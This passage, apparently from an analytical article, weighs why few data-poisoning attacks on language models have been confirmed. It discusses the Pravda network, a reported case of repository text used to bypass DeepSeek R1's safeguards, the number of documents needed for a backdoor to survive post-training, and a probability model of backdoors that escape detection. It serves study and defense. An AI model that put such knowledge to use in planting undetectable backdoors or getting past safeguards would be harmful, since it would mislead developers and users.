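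| Pravda network | Pro-Kremlin articles reached chatbots and web archives | Clear evidence of input through search, but none that training changed a model's answers |
| Warfarin, 2018 | A research study showed that altered medical data could mislead a model that sets drug doses | None, because it was an experiment |

Banerjee and Aarne report a stronger case. In 2025, they write, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator had put malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't check whether the text was in it. Text that bypasses a model's safeguards can also work on a model that never saw it in training. The case is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing R1 with a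 version trained without those repositories.

Attacks may be rare because they are difficult. The poisoned text has to get past the filters, change the model and survive post-training, and Souly and colleagues stress that they haven't demonstrated all of these steps together. The agent backdoor that survived post-training took about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the widely cited 250.

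Lack of motive is another explanation. Murphy and Stone describe attackers who act only when they expect to gain more than they spend. A propagandist or dishonest advertiser can influence a chatbot's answers within days by publishing a page that the chatbot will find, and so has little reason to attempt a slow and uncertain attack on training. Banerjee and Aarne accept that attacks meant only to make models less capable are unlikely for now. They expect the incentive to grow as governments rely on AI for more important work, and cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

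Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. How likely this is depends on the type of attack. If investigators have a probability d of discovering each one, and n attacks have taken place, the chance that they have found none is

(1 − d)^n

Suppose each hidden backdoor has a 10% chance of being discovered. The chance that all of them remain undiscovered would be 59% after five attacks and 0.5% after 50. Attacks that visibly damage a model might each have a 90% chance of being discovered, so the chance that all remain undiscovered would fall to 1% after two. These discovery rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that discoveries are independent, which they wouldn't be if all the backdoors evaded the same tests.

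The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence that obvious poisoning of major models is rare, but only weak evidence against a few backdoors whose triggers nobody has tried. It also gives little reassurance about the future, because attacks could increase quickly if attackers' motives changed.

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. If the companies planted harmless text through public routes and the developers tried to find it, the results would show how much the scarcity of known poisoning attacks is due to the difficulty of carrying them out and how much to poor detection.
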